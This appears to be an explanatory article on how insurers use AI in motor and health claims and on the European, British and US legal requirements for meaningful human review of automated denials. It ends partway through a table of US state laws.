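# Human oversight of automated insurance claims and the officers who answer for it

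## How insurers automate claims and where people review the result

An insurance claim is a request that an insurer pay for a loss or a service under a policy. Insurers have long used software to record claims and apply simple rules. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort claims, price damage, look for fraud and recommend whether to pay. When software takes a claim from receipt to payment or denial with no person involved, the industry calls it straight-through processing. Otherwise, a person called the reviewer checks what the software recommends. Lawmakers in several countries require this check for some adverse decisions, meaning decisions to deny, reduce, delay or end payment or cover.

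The value of a human review depends a good deal on when it happens in the claims process and what information the reviewer can still see.

### A motor claim

When a van runs into the back of a car, the car's driver reports the accident to an insurer, a step insurers call the first notice of loss. Traditionally, a call-centre clerk or an adjuster (the person who investigates and settles claims for the insurer) took the report. CIOL's *OutSystems Brings Agentic AI Into Insurance Claims Processing* describes a product in which AI agents take the driver's statement, collect the other party's details, analyse photographs of the damage and order a tow truck while the driver is still reporting. A person may take over if the caller asks for one or the account doesn't fit a template.

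Software then sorts the claim, sending a scraped bumper down a fast route and an injured passenger's claim to a specialist. Hippo (2026), a US home insurer, reports using a voice agent that flags inconsistencies in the customer's account of what happened and routes the claim. An adjuster can move a claim that is in the wrong queue, but has to notice the mistake first.

For the coverage check, the OutSystems agents use the insurer's own records to confirm whether the policy was in force on the day of the incident. An adjuster decides coverage questions that take judgment about wording and facts, such as whether a driver who was delivering pizzas had gone beyond "private use". The adjuster also decides liability (who was at fault) and payment.

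Image software can then estimate the price of the repair from photographs. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, lists image and invoice checks among the uses of AI that can speed up payment. For houses, Hippo uses aerial imagery and roof measurements, so it needs fewer site visits. But an adjuster who later doubts the estimate may have only the same pictures to compare it with.

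Fraud models typically run alongside these steps, scoring each claim by how closely it resembles past frauds. Investigators then review the claims that score high. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, though that count doesn't show how many of the claims were fraudulent. A flag alone can harm an honest claimant, because payment is delayed during the investigation.

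Software may then pay a small, clear claim automatically, while an adjuster decides a large or disputed one. At Allianz Partners, according to PYMNTS, AI agents cut processing time from days to minutes, and people still decided the claims. A driver who disagrees with the result can complain to the insurer and then, depending on the country, to an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.

### A health claim

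Health insurers often make decisions both before and after treatment. In prior authorization, the insurer decides beforehand whether it will cover the treatment. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, also describes concurrent review, which takes place while the patient is receiving care, and retrospective review of the claim afterwards.

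When a surgeon recommends a knee replacement, for example, hospital staff send the insurer a request, sometimes using AI to pull the supporting notes from the patient's record. The insurer's software extracts the diagnosis and history and determines whether the operation needs authorization. If it does, the insurer then decides whether the operation is medically necessary, which means that the patient's condition meets the insurer's clinical criteria for it.

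US health insurers use AI more often to approve requests than to deny them. The fullest evidence is in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators work together. Of 76 insurers selling comprehensive policies to individuals, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for approval, and 29 of them had it in production. For denial, the numbers were 9 and 4. One insurer described a model meant to approve a request or pass it to ordinary human review "and NOT to deny authorizations". In that design, a nurse or doctor working for the insurer sees only the requests that the software did not approve.

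After the operation, the insurer may review every few days whether the patient still needs inpatient rehabilitation. The hospital then sends its bill, and software checks the codes and prices and looks for duplicates. Insurers in the NAIC survey also mentioned AI that recommends claims for approval, assesses the risk in expensive ones and routes difficult ones to human examiners. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) counted 38 insurers in the individual market using, planning or exploring AI to refer claims suspected of fraud, and 29 doing so to decide automatically on claims that look honest.

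Some denials at this stage are made for administrative reasons, such as the plan excluding the service or the hospital entering the wrong code. KFF points out that many US state rules on AI cover only decisions about medical necessity, so they don't apply to these denials.

A patient whose claim is denied can appeal to the insurer. Patients with private insurance in the United States can then ask for an external review by a body independent of the plan. Patients and doctors now use AI to draft the appeal letters.

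### Rules, predictions, text and agents

"AI" covers quite different programs in these two stories, and a reviewer has to check each in a different way.

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automation. For example, a programmer writes a rule that denies a claim if the policy lapsed before the accident. KFF notes that decision trees of this sort have generated treatment approvals for some time. The rules can be wrong, but a reviewer can read a rule and see why it applied to a claim.

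Predictive models use patterns in past claims to score a new one, for example by the probability that it is fraudulent or that it meets the clinical criteria. The reviewer sees the score but often little of the reasoning behind it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model trained on an insurer's past denials can repeat old mistakes, because it is trained to treat those denials as correct.

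Generative AI can pull figures out of invoices, condense long medical files and draft letters. EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 European insurers and found that 64% of the uses they reported were back-office tools of this general type. The risk the insurers named most often was hallucination, or fluent but false output. A reviewer has to open the original file to catch a hallucination in a summary, so the summary saves less reading than intended.

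Agents carry out several steps in sequence and act on the results. The motor product, for example, takes a report, orders the tow and opens the claim. An early mistake, such as a wrong date of loss, then carries into every later step, so a reviewer who sees the case at the end needs a record of what the agent did, such as the log OutSystems keeps.

One claim can pass through all of these. For example, a generative tool reads a surgeon's letter, a predictive model scores the request, and a fixed rule approves any request above a set score.

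### Which cases a person sees

Insurers place reviewers in the process in different ways, and often combine them.

In the most thorough arrangement, a person reviews every case before the decision takes effect. The software may suggest an answer or only present information. NAIC asked about these separately, calling the first "augmentation" and the second "support", and used "automation" for software that acts with no human intervention. Reviewing a suggested answer is a different job from starting with the file, so the distinction is worth keeping.

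Under review by exception, software completes the cases it can handle and refers the rest to people. The approve-or-refer model for prior authorization works this way. It focuses medical reviewers' scarce time on hard cases, but they never see mistakes in the cases that the software doesn't refer.

In the third arrangement, people review decisions after the system has made them. An auditor might redo 200 of last month's automatic decisions by hand, or compare denial rates between regions and look into the outliers. These checks can expose faults that a reviewer could not see in any single file, but they help the people already affected only if the insurer reopens their claims.

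Some firms are moving towards this last approach because of agents. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that at roundtables the regulator held in late 2025, including one with insurers, several participants argued for more testing and monitoring of outcomes, and participants saw agents as a challenge to keeping a human in the loop. Nobody can approve each of the many small steps an agent takes in a minute, but a person may still be able to review the denial at the end.

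### Two errors, and who bears them

A claims system can refuse a claim it should have paid, or pay one it should have refused.

When an insurer wrongly denies a claim, the claimant bears the loss. A driver has to go without a car or borrow money to repair it, and a patient has to pay for an operation, wait for it or go without it. An appeal may reverse the denial, but Mello and colleagues note that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they struggle to understand the letters explaining the insurer's decision.

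A wrongful payment costs the insurer first, and other policyholders may pay later through higher premiums. When an American employer funds its own health plan, the employer bears the loss instead. The person who received the money has little reason to report the mistake, so the insurer has to find it.

This difference largely explains why insurers automate approvals and send denials to people. Most prior authorization requests are approved anyway, and Mello and colleagues argue that this makes the clear ones suitable for automation, which shortens patients' waits and gives clinicians more time for the rest. Too many approvals lose the insurer money under a system it chose and can adjust, while too many denials harm people who had no say and may lead to lawsuits and regulatory action. Legal duties also support human review of denials, as does a voluntary pledge that many US health insurers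 made in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials made on clinical grounds.

Insurers also have a financial incentive to deny claims, because they keep what they save on every wrongful denial that nobody challenges. Mello and colleagues warn that AI could make it cheaper to deny or delay care. They also point to evidence that many denials by human reviewers and older, non-AI software are wrong, so returning to purely manual work would not eliminate wrongful denials.

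### Automation bias

Sending denials to a person protects claimants only if that person is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or overlook what it fails to detect, despite contrary evidence. Suppose a photo tool prices a dented door at €600, but the garage's note in the same file records a bent frame, which costs far more to repair. The adjuster has seen the tool price doors correctly all morning and approves €600.

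Mello and colleagues worry about a less visible form of this in health insurance. When AI assembles the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer may open the file with a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny, and they accept that this would save less time. Saving time is much of the reason insurers buy the tools. Hippo, for one, expects its current claims staff to handle 30–35% more claims.

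One health insurer told NAIC that it looks for possible automation bias by using tools that monitor how long decisions take. Timing is a rough signal. A four-second denial of a complicated request is suspicious, but a reviewer can decide an easy case quickly and correctly, or spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the machine.

### Who answers for the result

Besides the reviewer, who checks the machine's proposal on an individual claim, three other people have a part in oversight.

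Data-protection law requires some organisations to appoint a data-protection officer as an independent adviser and monitor. An AI officer coordinates how an insurer governs AI, with powers that vary by firm. At Hippo, for example, the chief product officer chairs an AI committee. The accountable executive is a senior manager whom financial regulation holds personally responsible for a defined part of the business. In Britain, that responsibility applies whether a person or a machine produced the outcome, according to the law firm TLT's *Automated Decisions, Human Consequences* (2026).

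### How many insurers use AI

Sixteen US states sent the NAIC health survey to insurers in October 2024 and asked for answers by January 2025. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78, or 84%, were using AI. Another eight were planning to use it or exploring it, which brings the total to 92%, the figure Humphreys compares with earlier surveys of other lines of insurance. EIOPA reported comparable figures for Europe in May 2024.

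| Line of insurance | Place | Share of insurers | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | United States | 84% | Using AI |
| Health | United States | 92% | Using, planning or exploring |
| Motor | United States | 88% | Using, planning or exploring |
| Home | United States | 70% | Using, planning or exploring |
| Life | United States | 58% | Using, planning or exploring |
| Non-life | European Union | 50% | Using AI |
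| Life | European Union | 24% | Using AI |

The American rows do not make a fair ranking because the surveys counted different things as AI and their results came out in different years. The health and life surveys included generalized linear models, which are standard statistical formulas that add up weighted factors, but the motor and home surveys did not. The health survey also excluded scorecards that map a customer's characteristics to a decision by fixed rules, so an insurer could automate a good deal and still answer "no". *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) reported the motor result two years before the health result. Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the gap between surveys was skewing the comparison.

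The 84% figure for health insurers includes AI used for marketing and office work, so it doesn't show how many let AI decide claims. Of the 93 insurers, 31 (a third) had AI in production for claims adjudication, 18 for prior authorization and 42 for fraud detection. Other sources give higher percentages for claims adjudication. Mello and colleagues give 44%, which matches the NAIC table only if firms planning to start within a year count as users. Humphreys gives 62%, which matches if the total excludes firms with no use and no plans.

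In home insurance, InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*, a news report on the survey of 194 insurers, put the share using AI for claims at 54%.

Newer European figures cover only generative AI. Nearly two-thirds of the insurers in EIOPA's 2026 survey were using it, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. British figures vary with the question asked. Tech Monitor reported that 95% of insurers used AI in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, while Insurance Business' *Majority of UK insurers now running AI in core functions* reports that 55% said in 2026 that they had integrated it into some business functions. The two regulators' latest survey, summarised in Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), found that 86% of 196 firms used AI, but that figure covers financial services as a whole.

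## What European and British law asks of a human reviewer

European and British data-protection law has no general rule requiring an insurer to have a person review every denied claim, but an insurer has more to justify when nobody took a real part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by London's public-sector technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, describes two roles for human review. Review before a decision takes effect can keep the decision out of the "solely automated" category, which has its own restrictions. Review can also be a duty in itself, for example when a claimant asks for a person to reconsider a denial.

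### Article 22 and a denied claim

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this idea to a 1978 French law that barred judges from basing a decision on automated processing alone if it involved assessing a person's behaviour.

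Article 22 is worded as a right, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so an insurer can break it even if no claimant invokes it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, the Court set out three conditions for the prohibition to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect.

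Suppose a driver claims for a damaged car, and the insurer's software matches the photographs to an older accident and sends a letter refusing to pay. The refusal is plainly a decision. The Court reads the word broadly, so a reduced payment or a hold on payment probably counts too. The decision is solely automated if nobody at the insurer assessed the claim, even if an employee posted the letter.

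The refusal also has a legal effect, because it concerns money the driver may be owed under the policy. Rijo describes a legal effect as a change to someone's rights or contractual status. A hold is harder to classify. Two days' delay in paying for a bumper is unlikely to affect anyone significantly, but a driver left without a car for a month might lose their job.

Read literally, the prohibition also covers approvals, because an insurer that pays small claims automatically is making decisions with legal effects. A claimant who is paid in full, however, has little reason to object.

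### The three exceptions

An insurer may automate a decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent.

The contract exception seems to suit insurance, but its scope depends heavily on the word "necessary". The EU's data-protection authorities interpreted the word narrowly in guidelines adopted in 2017 (WP251). In their view, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same result. They accepted that a very large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. An insurer might rely on that argument after a hailstorm, but it is weaker for a few hundred disputed claims a month, which adjusters have always handled.

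The contract must also be between the insurer and the person whose data it uses. If a van hits the driver's car and the driver claims from the van owner's insurer, the driver has no contract with that insurer, so the insurer can't rely on this exception.

Consent has a different weakness. Under the GDPR, people must be free to refuse it, and claimants have little freedom to refuse if the insurer won't pay until they agree.

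The rules are stricter for health data. Even where an exception applies, an automated decision can't be based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The insurer needs suitable safeguards in either case. A health insurer that wants software to refuse claims for knee replacements therefore can't rely solely on its contract with the patient.

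An insurer that uses the contract or consent exception must let the claimant obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In SCHUFA, the Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must also provide at least these rights. The insurer normally has one month to respond to such a request. The reviewer may still confirm the denial.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a firm could use it even when a person could have made the decision. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. The summary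 of the GDPR amendments in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists none to Article 22. Negotiations with the European Parliament were to start once its members had agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until those talks produce a law, the original wording of Article 22 applies.

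### What counts as real involvement

An insurer can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. The authorities anticipated that some firms would do this in name only. Under WP251, a decision counts as human only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data.

A job title alone doesn't give a reviewer authority. An adjuster who needs a supervisor's signature to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it, has authority only to agree. Competence depends on the type of claim. Someone who prices car repairs well may be unable to judge whether a scan supports a knee operation. The requirement to consider all the relevant data is hard to meet with tools that condense files, because a reviewer who reads only an AI summary sees only what the software selected.

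WP251 sets no minimum time per file and no minimum override rate (the share of machine proposals that reviewers change), but both figures are useful evidence. If a reviewer closes 300 medical files in a morning, the insurer will find it hard to argue that the reviewer considered all the data in each.

In the large case most similar to an insurer's fraud flag, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board of EU data-protection authorities. Uber's systems had automatically suspended taxi drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and had permanently closed accounts when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while locked out. The investigation began with complaints from 171 drivers in France.

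Biçer (2026) reports in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that unnecessary detours could raise suspicion. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that people now take part in such decisions. It has appealed, so the courts may take a different view.

If that reasoning stands, an insurer whose software stops payment on a fraud flag could also be making a prohibited decision, because the authority treated Uber's suspensions in the fraud cases as prohibited even though they were temporary. A delay in paying a repair bill may matter less to someone than lost earnings, but a delayed disability payment can be just as serious.

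### When a score is already the decision

Many insurers would reply that their software only produces a score and that staff decide. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a similar defence.

A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

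The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get the extra information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had not made a decision, or from the bank, because banks generally don't have it.

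A motor insurer that buys fraud scores from an outside company is in much the same position as the bank. If its staff refuse nearly every claim that scores above 90, the outside company is probably making an automated decision whenever it issues such a score, and needs an exception of its own. If investigators examine those claims and pay half of them, the score doesn't determine the refusal. It may still determine a delay if a score above 90 automatically stops payment and the investigation takes six weeks.

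The case is less clear when the insurer runs the model itself. The same company then produces the score and makes the decision, so a claimant knows whom to ask, and the gap in protection that concerned the Court doesn't arise. The main issue is whether the insurer's reviewer was really involved in the decision. SCHUFA should still help a claimant who argues that the reviewer's sign-off meant nothing because the score had already determined the result.

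Some health insurers also use software to predict how long a patient will need care. A prediction of 14 days' rehabilitation does not decide anyone's cover if the hospital only uses it to plan beds. But if the insurer's nurses end cover on day 14 for almost everyone with that prediction, the prediction looks a lot like OQ's credit score.

The Court gave no percentage at which strong reliance begins. A high rate of agreement would not prove strong reliance either, because careful nurses would often agree with an accurate tool. A court would learn more from what the nurses did when the patient's file supported a different answer from the tool's.

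### What the insurer has to explain

A claimant subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained that phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check.

According to Rijo's summary, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must put that argument to the data-protection authority or a court rather than simply refuse. An Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

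The judges also held that sending someone a complicated formula is not enough. They suggested that a firm could show how far different personal data would have changed the result. It might tell the driver with the rejected photographs that the software treated a dent as old because a similar one appears in a picture from 2023. The driver could then respond, perhaps with a garage receipt.

This duty affects reviewers too, since a person who reconsiders the denial needs the same information. An insurer that updates its model every month has to keep a record of the model version and data behind each decision, or nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision.

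The right to this explanation is clearest for decisions that fall under Article 22. An insurer that adds a genuine reviewer may therefore owe the claimant less information about the software, even if the reviewer relied on it a good deal. Insurance law may still require the insurer to give reasons for the denial, but those reasons needn't describe how the software works.

### Germany's rule for insurance claims

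Germany has used the exception for national laws to write a rule for insurance. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act of 2017 permits solely automated decisions about benefits under an insurance contract in two situations.

The first applies when the insurer grants the request. This removes the doubt about automatic approvals and also covers people who have no contract with the insurer, such as the driver claiming from the van owner's insurer. Software can pay that driver in full without an adjuster.

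In the second situation, the insurer applies binding rules on fees for medical treatment. German regulations limit what doctors may charge private patients. If a doctor bills €300 for a service capped at €210, a private health insurer's software can cut the payment to €210. The insurer must then offer human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the result. It must tell the patient about these rights no later than in the letter that reduces the payment. Section 37 also lets insurers use health data for both kinds of decision if they take suitable protective measures.

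Neither situation covers a refusal on the ground that an operation isn't medically necessary or that the damage to a car looks old. An insurer needs a real human decision for those refusals, or one of the other exceptions. German lawmakers drew the line roughly where many insurers already draw it for commercial reasons.

SCHUFA leaves some uncertainty about national rules of this kind. The Court held that they must include suitable safeguards and respect the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy and fairness. The case concerned section 31 of the German act, on credit scoring, and the Court did not examine section 37.

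### The United Kingdom's replacement

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A British insurer may now generally take significant decisions by software alone, as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It no longer has to fit an ordinary motor claim into one of the three EU exceptions.

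The safeguards resemble those in the EU. The insurer must give the claimant information about the decision and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result.

Under British law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The phrase "in the taking of the decision" suggests that a review on appeal comes too late to count. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying cases that do or don't qualify. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the insurance law firm Kennedys, advises companies to watch for these regulations.

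Two restrictions matter for insurers. The better known one covers health data and other sensitive information. Software alone may not take a significant decision that rests even partly on health data unless one of two conditions holds:

- The claimant has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision.
- The decision is necessary for a contract with the claimant, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

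Insurers may be able to meet the second condition, because the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains a substantial-public-interest provision for insurance that expressly includes administering a claim. A health insurer can try to use this provision, but has to show that both the automated decision and the use of health data are necessary. The restriction also applies to motor insurance when a claim includes an injury, though a claim for a dented door normally involves no health data.

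Under the other restriction, a firm may not leave a decision to software alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests" for that decision. The 2025 Act created this lawful basis, which covers preventing and detecting crime and spares a firm the usual weighing of its interests against the individual's. An insurer could use it to run a fraud model, for example, but would then need a person to decide whether to refuse the claim. Alternatively, the insurer could rely on ordinary legitimate interests and do the weighing.

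The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published its draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* in March 2026. It covers what counts as a solely automated decision, the health-data conditions and each safeguard. The law firm Wiggin notes in *Automated decision making* that the ICO interprets "decision" broadly. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned to finish the guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code on AI and automated decisions is unlikely to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more force than guidance.

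Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the ICO's work on recruitment, where many employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in those decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to inconsistent practice on meaningful involvement. Insurers buy similar tools under similar labels, so a vendor's description of its product as "decision support" is weak evidence that people take a meaningful part in deciding claims.

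### The EU AI Act

Data-protection law mostly deals with a reviewer's part in a decision. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules about the reviewer's tools, and the strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk.

Under Article 14, a company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

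- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the firm using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A screen that lets reviewers agree with one click but makes them send a manager a written report if they disagree would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

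Most claims systems probably fall outside the rules for high-risk uses. EIOPA (2025) lists the high-risk uses in insurance as risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Insurers normally use "risk assessment" to mean judging an applicant before they offer cover and set a premium. Deciding whether to pay a claim is a separate, later task. The list does not include motor or home insurance.

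Two borderline cases need more care. A health insurer that uses a claims model's output to help set a customer's renewal premium is using the model for pricing. A separate entry covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide on essential benefits and healthcare services. A public sickness fund that uses a system to refuse treatment could come under that entry, though a private insurer making the same refusal would not.

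None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for uses on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI built into products under EU safety laws has until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

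One duty does apply to ordinary claims departments. Firms that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's risk class. The amendment softened this duty, so an insurer doesn't have to guarantee that each reviewer reaches a particular level of understanding. A training course may satisfy the duty even if it doesn't make reviewers better at spotting wrong denials.

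### What EIOPA expects outside the high-risk class

For most claims systems, the closest thing to an insurance-specific rule on oversight is an opinion EIOPA published in August 2025. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, interprets existing law, mainly the Solvency II Directive, which covers how insurers manage risk, and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which covers how firms sell insurance. It excludes systems that are high-risk or prohibited under the AI Act.

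EIOPA treats human oversight as one of several controls, alongside data governance, record-keeping, fairness, cyber security and explainability. It expects suitably trained staff to oversee a system throughout its life, and it also addresses how insurers divide the roles. Someone should therefore check the system when the insurer chooses the training data and when it changes the model, as well as when reviewing individual claims.

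The controls should be proportionate to the risk, so an insurer can reasonably spend less effort on a tool that sorts incoming mail than on one that recommends ending hospital cover. The other controls also affect reviewers. For example, a nurse can't seriously question a recommendation if the insurer kept no record of the data behind it.

EIOPA's opinion sets no new requirements, so it doesn't give a claimant a right to a human decision. A supervisor can use it when examining an insurer's governance, even before anyone complains. EIOPA plans more detailed work on particular AI systems, which might eventually give insurers more guidance on reviewing individual claims.

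### One denial under each set of rules

Suppose a private health insurer covers rehabilitation after knee replacements. A patient's surgeon asks for 21 days, but software from an outside company predicts that the patient will need 14. One of the insurer's nurses sees the prediction and an AI summary, but not the surgeon's letter. The nurse can accept 14 days with one click but needs a manager's approval for more. The team has extended cover beyond the prediction in two of its last 400 cases. The nurse accepts the prediction after 40 seconds, and the insurer tells the patient that her cover will end on day 14.

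| Rules | Do they apply to this denial? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Very probably. The nurse had little authority to disagree and did not see all the relevant data. | The insurer needs the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, because it used health data. Otherwise the denial is unlawful. |
| SCHUFA ruling | Probably. The insurer draws strongly on another company's prediction. | The software company needs an exception of its own and must explain the prediction to the patient. |
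| Germany, section 37 | The section doesn't authorise the denial. | The insurer refused part of the request, and a predicted length of stay is not a fee rule. |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Probably. The nurse's involvement does not look meaningful. | The insurer must meet one of the two health-data conditions and provide all four safeguards. |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not. The software neither prices cover nor assesses an applicant. | The insurer has no Article 14 duties for this tool, but must support its nurses' AI literacy. |
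| EIOPA's opinion | Yes, as guidance on how the insurer governs the tool. | A supervisor could ask why nurses don't see the surgeon's letter and why they almost never extend cover. |

If the nurse instead reads the whole file, phones the ward, has the power to grant 21 days and still decides on 14, the denial falls outside Article 22 and the British restrictions on automated decisions, even if the nurse is medically wrong. The patient would have to challenge it like any other denial, through the insurer's complaints process, an ombudsman or a court.

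## What United States law asks of a human reviewer

The United States has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so whether a person must review a denial depends on the kind of insurance, the state and, usually, whether the insurer refused for medical reasons. The patient whose rehabilitation cover ended on day 14 could have a firm right to a clinician's decision or a much vaguer right, depending on who pays her medical bills.

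### Who regulates which cover

States regulate the health insurance that people buy for themselves and that employers buy for their staff. Many employers instead pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurer or another administrator to process the claims. A worker in one of these self-funded plans may carry a card with an insurer's logo and not know that the employer bears the cost.

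The federal Department of Labor oversees self-funded plans under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). KFF explains that ERISA generally exempts private employers' self-funded plans from state insurance law and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review too. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

Separate rules apply to two other large groups, people in Medicare Advantage plans and people on Medicaid. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover mainly older people under contract with Medicare, the federal health programme. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, often through private managed-care companies that a state hires. If the rehabilitation patient lived in Washington State, which passed a law on AI and prior authorization in 2026, her position would be as follows.

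| Her cover | Main rules on reviewing a denial | Does Washington's AI law protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| A policy she bought herself | State insurance law | Yes |
| A policy her employer bought from an insurer | State insurance law and ERISA | Yes |
| A private employer's self-funded plan | ERISA | Probably not |
| Medicare Advantage | Federal Medicare rules | No |
| Medicaid managed care | Federal Medicaid rules and the state's contract | Not yet |

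The last row reflects a choice by the Washington State Legislature, whose *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) declares an intent to extend the protections to Medicaid managed care "as soon as feasible". For now, federal rules require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make a Medicaid managed-care denial, but they don't mention AI.

ERISA entitles workers in self-funded plans to a "full and fair" review of a denied claim, and they can ask for an external review, as other privately insured patients can. But the Department of Labor hasn't explained what a full and fair review means when software made or recommended the decision. ERISA also requires employers to act in their workers' interest and monitor the companies they hire, but KFF notes that workers have so far had no success suing employers for failing in these duties over health plans.

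One federal case suggests how the existing rules could apply. The Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without assessing medical necessity for each one. The case ended in a settlement that set up a fund for people whose claims the administrator had wrongly denied, so the court did not rule on how much human review ERISA requires.

### Medicare Advantage

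Under federal rules in effect since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans may use AI to help decide coverage, but they must base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual". Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional must review the decision. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) adds that the reviewer needs expertise in the field of medicine appropriate to the service.

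Under these rules, a plan can't end the rehabilitation patient's cover on day 14 merely because software predicted a 14-day stay from similar cases. Someone with relevant expertise has to consider, for example, that her wound is infected and she can't yet climb the stairs to her flat.

The rules don't specify how that professional should weigh the prediction, or require them to look at the patient's file before seeing the prediction. In late 2024 the Medicare agency proposed also requiring plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system was involved. The agency left this requirement out of the final rule in April 2025 but said it would keep considering whether to regulate AI further. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, is separately testing AI for some prior authorizations in six states.

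### Where the state laws stand

States have passed a growing number of laws on AI and medical denials since 2024, mostly by amending older rules on utilization review, in which a health insurer checks whether care is medically necessary. The dates below come from the enacted texts, the Kansas Legislative Research Department, KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, Mondaq and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws Limiting Use of Artificial* (2026).

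| Status | Laws and bills |
|---|---|
| In force | California SB 1120 (since 1 January 2025), Washington SB 5395 (11 June 2026), Iowa HF 2635 and Indiana HEA 1271 (both 1 July 2026) |
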